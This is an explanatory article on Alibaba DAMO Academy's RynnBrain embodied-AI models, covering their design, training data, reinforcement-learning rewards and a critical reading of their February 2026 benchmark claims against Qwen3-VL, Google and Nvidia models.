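# RynnBrain and Alibaba's push into physical AI amid China's February 2026 model releases

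## Robot models and Alibaba's robotics work before February 2026

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots from DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. DAMO released seven RynnBrain models on 10 February 2026, as Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) reported. Bloomberg's *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026) presented the release as a move against Google and Nvidia, which already had AI models for robots.

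The models have open weights, meaning DAMO published their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and run. A developer can release open weights without releasing the training data or code. RynnBrain belongs to a field called physical AI or embodied AI, which covers AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or another machine. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own arms, hands, sensors and controls.

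### How robot software divides the work

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put the fruit in a basket, and the table in front of it holds an apple, a banana, a mug and the basket. DAMO's launch video showed a robot doing roughly this, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain AI Model for Robots*.

A reasoning model handles the request first. It usually starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. Its developers then train it further to locate objects, reason about space and plan for a robot. The result is called an embodied reasoning model, or a robot "brain" in the press. For the fruit request, it has to exclude the mug, find the apple, banana and basket in the camera image, and put the steps in order. It normally does not control the motors itself.

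Grounding means tying words to places in an image, as points, boxes or paths. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) shows Google's format, in which image coordinates run from 0 to 1000 in each direction and the model writes a pair of numbers for each object. For a request to pick up a mug, a good point would be on the handle, which is the mug's affordance, the part of an object that allows an action. The pair of numbers only gives a place in a flat image, so a conventional motion planner needs the robot's 3D sensors to turn it into a position in the room.

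The other option is to hand the step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *RynnVLA-001* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DAMO built. It takes camera views from the front and the wrist, the robot's current state and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and it produces an action chunk, a short run of movements. The paper gives two reasons for not predicting one movement at a time. A single small movement barely changes the picture, so the model may repeat the same output and get stuck. Computing several movements in one pass is also faster.

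Motors need signals far more often than a large model can issue commands, so a controller supplies the signals in between. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnRCP* documents DAMO's version, a module named RobotMotion. It converts the model's separate, infrequent commands in real time into a continuous high-frequency signal that drives the arm.

After the arm lets go of the apple, the reasoning model checks a new picture and either repeats the step or moves on to the banana. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), calls the reasoning model the orchestrator and makes it responsible for detecting success. In the team's example of packing a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses a rain jacket and passes that instruction to the action model, which breaks it into segments of a few seconds each. The action model can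 also write out short intermediate steps before it acts, such as moving the gripper to the left, so the division between the two models is not sharp.

Much of the case for the split is about data. A VLM learns from the huge stock of pictures and text on the internet, while an action model needs recordings of robots at work. Jiang and colleagues point out that people typically produce these recordings by steering a physical robot by hand, which is slow and expensive. With so little data, action models struggle in unfamiliar settings. Brain models generalise better, but Huang (2026), setting out the case for RynnBrain in *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence*, explains that they generally lack memory and are prone to "physical illusions", which are plans or descriptions that do not fit the real scene.

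Alibaba addresses the first fault with what it calls spatio-temporal memory. The model uses earlier video frames and dialogue turns to recall where and when things happened. It should still be able to locate the basket if the basket is out of view by the time the arm holds the apple. Huang gives the example of a robot that leaves one task for another and later resumes the first where it stopped.

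### The Google and Nvidia models

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) is Google's planning model for robots. Parada (2025) announced it in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* on 25 September 2025, together with Gemini Robotics 1.5, an action model that carries out its instructions. When asked to sort rubbish by local rules, the planner can search the web for those rules, work out which object goes in which bin and issue the steps one by one. It can also call a specialised grasping model or a robot's own control software instead of Google's action model. Developers can set how long it reasons before answering, with longer reasoning making it slower but more accurate. In Google's own tests, it had the highest combined score on 15 academic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

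Huang repeats a claim that holds only on a fairly narrow reading, that RynnBrain gave robots spatio-temporal memory for the first time. Byrne and Xia had already shown Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 using a video of two arms tidying pens to list which pen went where, in order, with start and end times. Their example covered a short clip, whereas Alibaba claims memory of a robot's whole history of a task. Google has since replaced its model with the one launched on 30 July 2026 in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

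Cosmos-Reason2 is Nvidia's counterpart, first released on 19 December 2025. It takes video or images with a text prompt and returns only text, which can include the coordinates of points and boxes. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*, the model card for the smallest version, lists its uses as robot planning, searching and analysing camera footage from cities and factories, and labelling video to train other models. NVIDIA (2026) advertised versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters at the CES trade show, and the card now also lists one with 32 billion.

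According to the card, the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 is a further-trained copy of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open VLM, which is also the starting point for RynnBrain. The card compares Nvidia's models with Qwen models of the same size, using scores dated April 2026, after an update in March. At 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's version averaged 56.9 on robotics tests against 53.1 for Qwen, and the two tied at 44 on ERQA, a set of questions about robot scenes. On self-driving tests, Nvidia's version scored 67.9 against 46.4. On these figures, Nvidia's extra training helped much more with self-driving than with robotics.

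### DAMO Academy and the Qwen team

Two parts of Alibaba work on robot models. DAMO Academy made RynnBrain. Tongyi Lab makes Qwen, the company's main family of general AI models.

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, set up DAMO in 2017 as a broad research institute. Huang writes that repeated reorganisation over the past three years has narrowed its research to two areas, intelligence and computing. Embodied intelligence is one of five subjects under intelligence, which also include medical AI and genetics. Zhao Deli, who heads the embodied intelligence laboratory, placed RynnBrain within a layered design of "big and small brains". The ordinary Chinese word for the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, means "small brain". Google uses the same division between planning and action.

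RynnBrain depends on both units. In DAMO's technical report, *RynnBrain*, Dang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe giving Qwen3-VL broad training on embodied data. They call this stage pretraining, although the model had already learned from general data. They then post-trained copies of the resulting model, each for one kind of task, such as navigation. The base models come in three sizes. The largest, 30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token (a word, a fragment of a word or a small piece of an image). It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

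DAMO had released pieces of such a system during 2025. RynnEC, released that August, was a first attempt at the brain. Eight of its paper's nine authors also co-wrote the RynnBrain report. Dang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *RynnEC* that words alone are often too vague for a robot, so they let the user mark a region of a video and ask about it, and had the model answer by marking a region. For example, a user could outline one apple and ask how far it is from the basket.

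Training data was the hard part here too. The team filmed 20,832 first-person videos in more than 200 homes and used other models for most of the labelling. An earlier Qwen model listed the kinds of object in each video, and two vision models located the objects and tracked them from frame to frame. Other software reconstructed the rooms in 3D. Simple templates could then generate questions about distance, height and direction, with answers calculated from the geometry. People then filtered the questions about objects.

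RynnEC beat both general and specialised models on the team's own benchmark of 22 tasks. The test videos came from ten homes outside the training set, but they were part of the same filming project as the training videos, which probably gave RynnEC some advantage over models developed elsewhere.

RynnVLA-001, the action model of September 2025, was DAMO's attempt to get round the shortage of robot recordings by learning from people. Jiang and colleagues trained it in three stages:

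1. The model learned to predict the next frames of a video from one image and an instruction, using 12 million first-person clips of human hands at work and a further 244,000 clips of robots.
2. It learned to predict the path of the person's wrists along with the frames. A wrist is a fair stand-in for the end of a robot arm.
3. It trained on recordings from a real robot. The part that had predicted wrist paths gave way to a new one for the robot's movements, because human hands and robot arms move too differently to share it.

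The team then fine-tuned two well-known rivals, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and Physical Intelligence's Pi0, on the same robot recordings, and RynnVLA-001 had the highest success rate of the three. Using the same recordings makes this test fairer than most comparisons between published scores, although DAMO collected the recordings and ran the tests.

The first of those stages borrows from world models, which predict how a scene will change, often as video, given an action or a description. In the fruit example, a world model would generate frames of the gripper closing and the apple lifting off the table. DAMO's WorldVLA, also released in 2025, combined predicting the scene and choosing the action in one network so that each could improve the other. RynnVLA-002, which *VLANeXt Family* (2026) cites as a "unified vision-language-action and world model", followed in November.

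RynnRCP (RCP stands for Robotics Context Protocol) gives a robot's cameras and arms a common way to exchange data with a model that may run in the cloud. The package includes the RobotMotion controller and a physics simulator for testing movements before a real arm makes them. Its worked example uses the SO100, a small hobbyist arm, and support for more kinds of robot is still on the project's to-do list. By early 2026, DAMO had published something for each layer, but the three releases were separate projects, and RynnBrain was not simply a combination of them.

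The Qwen team turned to robotics later. Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) reported that Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then Qwen's technology lead, announced on X on 8 October 2025 that he had formed a "small team for robotics and embodied AI". TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025) quoted his reasoning that models which can use tools and plan over long stretches "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world". Lin named no product in the announcement, and the first suite of Qwen robot models arrived only in June 2026. Chen's *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* called it Alibaba's first suite of models for robots, although DAMO had by then been publishing robot models for most of a year.

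### Chinese rivals up to January 2026

China's robotics field was already crowded before RynnBrain appeared. According to the Beijing government's *World Robot Conference 2025* (2025), more than 200 Chinese and foreign robotics companies attended the event in August, and 50 of them showed humanoids. Huang cites figures from the research firm IDC that put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at close to 18,000, about six times the 2024 total, and sales at some $440 million, or roughly $24,000 a robot.

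Caixin's report includes a timeline, which the outlet labels as AI-generated, of competing releases. The first entry is Tairos, an open platform for embodied AI that Tencent's Robotics X laboratory and a partner laboratory in Futian released in July 2025. Robot arms made by Dobot later used it on factory lines, where they could work without constant reprogramming. On 5 January 2026, the start-up Galaxea AI introduced G0 Plus, a model that lets a robot follow spoken-style commands without special training for each task. Another start-up, Spirit AI, published Spirit-v1.5 on 10 January, having gathered its training data in varied surroundings so that the model would cope better with new ones.

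X Square Robot is the rival closest to Alibaba, which is also an investor in the company. Alibaba Cloud led a $140 million funding round in September 2025, according to TechNode. According to Caixin's timeline, X Square Robot announced another round of 1 billion yuan ($144 million) on 12 January 2026, with money from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

X Square's design also differs from DAMO's. In *具身智能元年* ("Year one of embodied intelligence"), Li (2025) describes watching one of the company's robots at the August conference fill and label a scented sachet to a visitor's taste, then place it in the visitor's moving palm. The company credited WALL-A, an end-to-end model in which a single network turns camera input into movement without a separate planner.

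## How RynnBrain was built

DAMO built RynnBrain by further training Qwen3-VL models, and left the network largely as the Qwen team had designed it. In the technical report, dated a week after the launch, Dang and colleagues describe training all the parameters of the 2B, 8B and 30B-A3B versions on data about rooms, objects and household tasks. RynnBrain differs from Qwen3-VL mostly in its training data and the form of its answers.

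### The parts that came from Qwen3-VL

Qwen3-VL has three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing a small patch of the image. A connecting network merges each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token. A language model then takes the visual tokens and the user's text tokens as one sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time.

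RynnBrain also keeps two refinements that the Qwen team described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The language model receives features from three levels of the encoder, which gives it both fine detail and the overall content of the picture without lengthening the sequence. Each visual token also carries a position in time, height and width, which Qwen3-VL encodes evenly. Earlier Qwen models encoded the three unevenly, which hurt their understanding of long videos.

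DAMO treats a photograph as a video with one frame. For longer videos, it samples frames at regular intervals, and questions and answers can refer to a frame by its number. A question about one picture of a kitchen therefore has the same form as a question about a video of a walk through the whole flat.

### How a place becomes a token

Suppose a camera picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the handle of a mug is 832 pixels from the left and 396 from the top. DAMO's format divides each number by the width or height of the picture and multiplies by 1,000:

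832 ÷ 1,280 × 1,000 = 650  
396 ÷ 720 × 1,000 = 550

The correct answer is then the frame number followed by (650, 550), between markers that label the pair as an affordance point. The robot's software converts the pair back to a pixel position. One step on the scale is 1.28 pixels across and 0.72 pixels down, so rounding moves the point by less than a pixel.

The model produces 650 the same way it produces a word, by giving each possible next token a probability. It uses the same scale for other kinds of location. It gives a box as two opposite corners, a free area (such as an empty stretch of worktop) as a set of points, and a movement path as up to ten points in order. For a grasp, it gives the four corners of a tilted rectangle, which fix the gripper's position, angle and opening. In July, *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added contact points and, for the two smaller models,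 3D boxes.

Training minimises the following loss, where V is the video or image and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, V)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The formula doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the right one, so when the answer is 650, it doesn't favor 651 over 10. DAMO added a measure of distance only later, in the rewards for its reasoning model.

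Qwen3-VL, RynnBrain's base model, already used the scale from 0 to 1,000. The Qwen team had also trained it on boxes, points, affordance labels such as "graspable", and 3D boxes estimated from a single picture. RynnBrain's spatial answers extend these abilities, and the 3D boxes of July partly restore something the February training mix had left out.

DAMO changed how much each training sample counts. A point takes a handful of tokens, while a description of a video may take hundreds. If every token counted equally, a 500-token description would weigh 50 times as much as a 10-token point. Dang and colleagues average the loss within each sample first, which gives the two equal weight. They say this makes training faster because the processors no longer have to exchange token counts, but it also suits a model whose most important answers are short. The Qwen team had moved the other way with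 Qwen3-VL, from equal weight per sample to a compromise that gives longer answers more weight.

The same spread of lengths can leave some processors idle while others work through long videos. DAMO's software sorts each batch by length and assigns the longest remaining sample to the processor with the least work. Together with the change to the loss, this doubled training efficiency. In Alibaba's English announcement, Crystal Liu calls the training system RynnScale.

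### Twenty million samples, nearly all about seeing

The pretraining data divide into four categories. The figures below add up the subtotals that Dang and colleagues give.

| Category | Samples (millions) | Share | Typical content |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| General | 4.80 | 24.1% | Descriptions of and questions about ordinary images and videos |
| Cognition | 7.67 | 38.6% | Questions about objects, distances, numbers of things, written text and first-person tasks |
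| Localization | 7.26 | 36.5% | Boxes, areas, affordances, movement paths and grasps |
| Planning | 0.16 | 0.8% | The next step of a task, with places marked |
| Total | 19.89 | 100% | |

The launch publicity and the technical report's introduction both give a total above 20 million. The gap may come from the grasp data, which is listed as 1.00 million samples in the report's table but 1.3 million in its text. The higher figure would bring the total to 20.19 million.

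The general data help the model keep its ordinary abilities while it learns about robots. Much of the rest also came from public collections, including all 2.77 million samples on first-person tasks. DAMO created its own questions about objects and distances with the method it had developed for RynnEC, producing 712,000 questions about objects and roughly 1.13 million about space.

The data on reading text in a scene show how DAMO divided the work between models and people:

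1. A text-detection model searched three public collections of first-person video and yielded 85,324 short clips with writing in them.
2. Human annotators transcribed the text, outlined it, and marked the frame where it first appeared and the frame where it was clearest.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 256,000 questions that a person in the scene might ask, and templates produced another 722,000.
4. A filter removed the GPT-5.2 questions that a model could answer without looking at the video.

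In one of DAMO's examples of this skill, the model has to read the name on a packet to answer which brand of sponge to use for cleaning up. People supplied the facts in this process, and models produced the bulk of the data. Dang and colleagues describe this as their general policy, with human effort reserved for the decisions that matter most. This makes 20 million samples feasible, but people have not checked every question, and the labelling models' mistakes can remain wherever people only filter the results.

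The training data for locating things in video depended more on people, and DAMO had far less of it. A language model wrote the instructions, and annotators chose the frame and marked the place in 6,000 video segments each for areas, affordances and movement paths. Public data added 222,000 video samples for areas, and DAMO's tracking method produced 300,000 first-person samples for finding objects. For movement paths, however, the 6,000 segments made up about 1% of the total, and nearly all the other samples used still images. The model was therefore trained on few examples of finding the right moment in a video and then drawing a path, an ability DAMO advertises.

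Planning accounts for less than 1% of the pretraining samples, the smallest share. An in-house model divided long tasks into short steps, which people then checked. Each step names the action and marks the object, where to hold it and where to put it down. With so few planning samples, pretraining taught RynnBrain mainly to see and locate, and DAMO left longer tasks to a separate planning model.

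### What the memory consists of

RynnBrain's spatio-temporal memory consists mainly of the earlier frames in its input, and the model can refer back to any of them. In one of DAMO's examples, which uses a first-person video of someone in a kitchen, the model is asked where the person put a steel container and answers that it is on the table. The network keeps no record of the kitchen after answering, so other software has to save the frames and supply them again with the next question.

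The length of the input therefore limits the memory. When training the chain-of-point and navigation models, Dang and colleagues sampled two frames a second, up to 2,048 frames, or about 17 minutes of video. They capped the whole sequence at 16,384 tokens. At the maximum number of frames, that allows at most 8 tokens a frame, and the instruction and answer count toward the same cap.

Eight tokens can represent a frame only very coarsely. Each visual token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 640 by 480 photograph takes 300 tokens. A one-minute clip has 120 frames and could use up to 136 tokens for each. Under these settings, longer videos get less detail per frame, so a small object that appeared briefly 15 minutes earlier would be hard to recover.

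Qwen3-VL accepts 256,000 tokens, so the design permits more than the cap DAMO chose for training. In its tests, DAMO used at most 512 frames per video, which cover a little over four minutes at two frames a second. It sampled longer videos less often, so a 17-minute video would be sampled at one frame every two seconds.

The planning model has a second kind of memory, its own dialogue history. At each turn it receives a new view of the scene and writes the next step, with the earlier turns still in the conversation. If it has to share out cups among three people, then after two cups the history contains the two steps already planned, and the latest picture shows where the third cup is. DAMO marked places only in the last frame of each turn, so the coordinates always refer to the current view. A version trained on single turns, with no history, failed nearly all the harder tasks.

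Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, repeats the launch claim that a robot can resume an interrupted task. With this arrangement, the planner could plausibly do so while the turns about the first task are still in its input. It would have to use the history to identify which steps it had planned, and the new picture to determine whether anything had moved in the meantime.

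Dang and colleagues do not report an experiment of this kind. Each of their four planning tasks follows a single instruction without interruption. They also don't describe a way to save or condense the history once it becomes too long for the input. Their conclusion lists "memory modules" as a separate component of future robot systems, alongside the brain. RynnBrain's memory is closer to a recording of recent events that the model can consult than to a lasting record of what a robot has done in a house.

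### Reasoning with marked places

Chain-of-point reasoning is DAMO's attempt to reduce physical illusions, such as a plan for an object that is not there. The model, RynnBrain-CoP, alternates between text and coordinates as it reasons, linking each object or area to a location in a particular frame.

In one example, the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. The model first marks the sofa with four points in frame 7. It then looks for patterned pillows there, picks the one on the far left and gives its bounding box, from (213, 185) to (480, 489). It reasons that a soft object is best held by its main body, and answers with the point (347, 369), just below the center of the box.

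The coordinates make the model's reasoning easier to check, and DAMO's own examples show why checking is useful. In the pillow example, the text mentions two patterned pillows, but the model gives only one box. In another example, where the robot has to move black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack, the model's box for the chopsticks ends at 206 on the horizontal scale, but its path for moving them starts at 258, outside the box. Marking places gives the model something definite to reason from, but its final answer may not match what it marked.

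DAMO first taught the model this style by training it for one pass on worked examples. A much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote the reasoning for each task and put brackets around every object or area it mentioned. An in-house model then labeled each bracketed item as an object or an area. Human annotators reviewed the text, chose the frame that showed each item most clearly, and marked the item with a box or a set of points. DAMO inserted these boxes and points into the reasoning.

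DAMO then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a formula to score the answers the model wrote. It chose 30,000 samples by difficulty, keeping those on which the model already scored between 40 and 80 out of 100. It also added some on which the model had picked the wrong frame.

### Rewards for areas, affordances and paths

Before calculating a reward, DAMO rescales all coordinates to run from 0 to 1. Dang and colleagues give different reward formulas for different types of answer.

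**Area.** The reward is the share of the model's points that fall inside the correct outline. If the model places five points to mark an empty shelf and four fall inside the outline, it earns 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on how much of the area the points cover, so a single point inside the outline earns the full 1.0.

The affordance reward is exp(−λD), where λ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls as D grows. To get D, DAMO averages the distance from each predicted point to the nearest correct one, does the same from each correct point to the nearest prediction, and takes the mean of the two averages. Suppose annotators marked two points 0.4 apart and the model found exactly one of them. The first average is 0. The second penalises the missing point, giving (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2, so D is 0.1.

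**Trajectory.** The reward has the same form, but D is the discrete Fréchet distance between the predicted path and the correct one. DAMO first places the same number of evenly spaced points on each path. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each can stop but not turn back, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. If the predicted path has the right shape but lies 0.1 too far to the right throughout, D is 0.1. A path through the right places in reverse order would score badly.

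These formulas score only the points in the final answer. The intermediate marks, the distinctive part of the method, do not directly affect the reward, so the model can receive a high reward even when its reasoning and answer disagree. The formulas also have no term for the choice of frame, so it is unclear from them how the added examples of wrong frames would correct that fault.

DAMO turned the rewards into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many forms of reinforcement learning need a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO saves that memory by taking several answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. DAMO used groups of five. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

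A = (reward − mean of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Take five answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4:

1. The mean is 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6.
2. The differences from the mean are 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and −0.2.
3. Their squares add up to 0.08. Dividing by 5 gives 0.016, and the square root is a standard deviation of about 0.1265.
4. The best answer has an advantage of 0.2 ÷ 0.1265, or about 1.58.

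The worst answer has an advantage of −1.58 and the three in the middle have 0. Training then makes the tokens of the best answer more likely and those of the worst less likely. (Some software divides by 4 in the third step, which would make the best advantage 1.41.)

If all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This justifies DAMO's filter, because questions that are very easy or far too hard tend to produce identical scores. Two other settings keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself. Over ten passes through the 30,000 samples, the model wrote about 1.5 million answers.

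### The navigation, planning and action models

RynnBrain-Nav follows spoken-style directions through a building, such as leaving a room, turning right after the white desk and stopping at the vending machines. Its only visual input is what an ordinary colour camera on the robot would capture. After each picture, it chooses one of four actions: move forward 30 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left, turn 15 degrees right, or stop. Its previous pictures and actions stay in the conversation, as they do for the planner.

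Dang and colleagues trained it in a simulator, on 450,000 clips of routes through 60 scanned buildings and 300,000 samples from a larger collection. The clips show correct routes, and a model trained only on those may not recover from a wrong turn. To address this, DAMO used a method called DAgger. It had the model navigate the simulated buildings on its own, added the resulting routes to the training data, and trained the model again. The first two rounds helped considerably and the third very little.

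RynnBrain-Plan breaks a long task into steps for another system to carry out. Each step is a sentence that includes locations, such as the box around an object, the point where the gripper should hold it and the area where it should go. DAMO collected 100 expert demonstrations each of sorting food, tidying a desk and setting out tableware. That is very little data for a model of this size. It was probably enough because pretraining had already taught the model to find the objects, so the demonstrations mainly had to teach it to keep track of a task over many turns.

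RynnBrain-VLA carries out the steps. DAMO built it on the smallest model, the 2B, to keep the delay between picture and movement short. Its input contains the step in words with coordinates, the first frame of the task, the current pictures from three cameras and the robot's state. It produces a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into usable movements. Some action models attach a separate network for this, but DAMO used the language model itself and added only three small layers to convert the numbers.

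The training data came from people steering a Franka robot arm through six pick-and-place tasks with three kinds of object. Unlike RynnVLA-001, DAMO's 2025 action model, this model did not first learn movements from human hands. It relied on RynnBrain's ability to locate things.

The coordinates connect the planner to the action model. If three identical bowls are on a table, the planner uses a box and a point to mark which one the arm should pick up. The action model depends on the planner, so if the planner marks the wrong bowl, the arm will probably pick that one up.

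### Which seven models DAMO released

The launch reports and the technical report list different models, although the launch reports' count of seven seems to match the technical report's three base sizes and four variants. On the project page, Dang and colleagues name the three base models but only three specialised ones, for planning, navigation and chain-of-point reasoning, and leave out RynnBrain-VLA. Liu gives the same list.

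| Model | Sizes in the main tests | Output | On the release list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain | 2B, 8B, 30B-A3B | Text and places | Yes |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 8B | Reasoning with marked places, then an answer | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Plan | 8B, 30B-A3B | The next step, with places | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 8B | One of four moves | Yes |
| RynnBrain-VLA | 2B | Movements of a robot arm | No |

The most likely explanation is that DAMO counted the planner twice, which would bring the total to seven: three base models, two planners, one navigation model and one chain-of-point model. The project page gives no sizes for the specialised models, so this count is based on the sizes DAMO tested.

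In the technical report, Dang and colleagues write that they have released "all code, model checkpoints, and benchmarks", and that the full family is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The release lists do not support this claim for the action model, and the statement does not mention the training data. A developer who downloaded RynnBrain in February received models that could locate objects, plan a task and choose a route, but still had to supply the part that moves the robot's arm.

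## What RynnBrain's February 2026 tests showed

At the launch, Alibaba claimed record results on 16 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Techzine's *Alibaba launches open source AI model RynnBrain for robotics* listed Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 as the rivals in the comparison. DAMO's technical report covers 28 benchmarks, 20 on robot-related skills and 8 on general understanding of pictures and video. It also covers tests of navigation, planning and grasping.

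### Whether RynnBrain set 16 records

RynnBrain's ranking depends on which models count as competitors. Dang and colleagues compared RynnBrain's 8B model with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from other teams. It came first on 20 of the 28 benchmarks and tied for first on another.

DAMO compared the 30B-A3B model with a stronger set of models, including larger open models and three proprietary ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It came first on 10 benchmarks and tied on one. Using the best score from any size of RynnBrain doesn't raise that total. The claim of 16 records is therefore plausible among open models of similar size, but false when all the models in DAMO's tables are included.

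Four of the 30B model's 10 first places were on RynnBrain-Bench, DAMO's own benchmark. Two more were on grasp-rectangle tests, in which the model marks where a gripper should close. On one of these, RynnBrain scored 33.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 33.2. Li and colleagues abandoned the format in July because most objects can be grasped well in many ways, and comparing an answer with a single reference rectangle can penalise a grasp that would work.

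The claim is much stronger against Nvidia. RynnBrain-8B beat the 8B version of Cosmos-Reason2 on 25 of the 28 benchmarks. However, DAMO produced 27 of Nvidia's 28 scores. Of these, 21 are marked as its reruns, and the other six are on RynnBrain-Bench. Reruns are often unavoidable because many models have no published score on a given test, but they let a competitor choose the prompts and settings. One rerun can be checked against Nvidia's model card, which lists a score of 44 on ERQA for a later update of Cosmos-Reason2. DAMO's rerun gave the model a slightly higher score of 46.0.

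### What the training added to Qwen3-VL

Qwen3-VL is the most informative comparison, because RynnBrain started as a copy of it. The table shows selected results for the 8B versions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-VL | RynnBrain | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MindCube | Working out a layout from a few views | 36.0 | 56.6 | +20.6 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial relations and free space | 58.2 | 73.1 | +14.9 |
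| EgoTaskQA | First-person videos of tasks | 57.8 | 72.5 | +14.7 |
| VSI-Bench | Sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms | 60.3 | 71.0 | +10.7 |
| MMSI | Spatial reasoning across several pictures | 29.6 | 39.6 | +10.0 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described place | 53.4 | 59.2 | +5.8 |
| ERQA | Mixed questions about robot scenes | 44.8 | 46.8 | +2.0 |
| QAEgo4D | Recalling events from first-person video | 44.0 | 43.9 | −0.1 |
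| RealWorldQA | General questions about everyday pictures | 71.5 | 67.3 | −4.2 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Written text in first-person video | 38.9 | 31.6 | −7.3 |

DAMO's training substantially improved RynnBrain's spatial skills and slightly reduced its general ability. Its scores rose by an average of 8.1 points across the 13 public robot-related benchmarks that use a 0 to 100 scale, and fell by an average of 0.8 points across the eight general benchmarks.

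Some of the gain probably comes from training on similar questions. DAMO's training data included EgoTaskQA and the dataset behind another benchmark, Open-X VQA, and RynnBrain gained more than 14 points on each. Such datasets normally keep their test questions separate, so RynnBrain did not necessarily see the answers, but it had trained on the same style of question, which Qwen3-VL may not have done. This is less likely to explain the gain on MindCube, which was the largest, because DAMO lists no training dataset of that name.

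A more specific problem with VSI-Bench is that many of its questions are about the size of an object or a room, and a model can learn typical sizes without looking at the video. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) describes an experiment in which guessing the average sizes from the benchmark's answers solved a significant part of the test.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) compared seven models with and without the video. Cambrian-S had one of the two highest scores without it, and RynnBrain was trained on VSI-590K, the dataset made for Cambrian-S. Some of RynnBrain's 10.7-point gain may therefore come from learned statistics, but probably not all of it. *Beyond 3D VQAs* treats falling scores on other spatial tests, including MMSI, as a sign that a model has memorised such statistics, but RynnBrain's MMSI score rose by 10 points.

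RynnBrain's small lead over Qwen3-VL on Google's ERQA benchmark is hard to distinguish from chance. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives the benchmark's size as 400 multiple-choice questions, so the two-point lead amounts to eight questions.

On QAEgo4D, RynnBrain-8B did no better at recalling events from a video than Qwen3-VL, the model it was built on. This matters because memory was central to Alibaba's publicity. Cosmos-Reason2 beat both with 46.9. The 30B versions of RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL tied at 47.3, even though DAMO had included QAEgo4D in its training data.

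The loss on EgoTextVQA is surprising, since DAMO trained the model on about a million questions about text in first-person video. One possible cause is answer length. In its test prompt, DAMO asked for an answer "as detailed as possible", while RynnBrain's sample answers to such questions are a few words long. The 30B model also scored lower than Qwen3-VL on this test, with 34.6 against 41.3.

### RynnBrain against Google's models

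RynnBrain-30B-A3B beat Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, on 13 benchmarks, lost on 14 and tied on one. RynnBrain's biggest leads were on tests close to its training data, such as VSI-Bench and Open-X VQA. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on several tests of broader reasoning. It scored 70.5 on ERQA against RynnBrain's 46.3, a difference of about 97 questions, and led 49.2 to 39.5 on MMSI.

The main tables in the February report leave out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model in the launch claim. Li and colleagues added it to their tables in July, together with the 32B version of Cosmos-Reason2. Their scores can be set beside the February results on five benchmarks:

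| Benchmark | RynnBrain 30B-A3B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cosmos-Reason2 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 74.5 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 54.8 | 70.5 | 45.3 |
| RoboSpatial | 70.0 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| MindCube | 63.4 | 54.7 | 70.8 | 39.4 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 48.5 | 65.5 | 45.5 |

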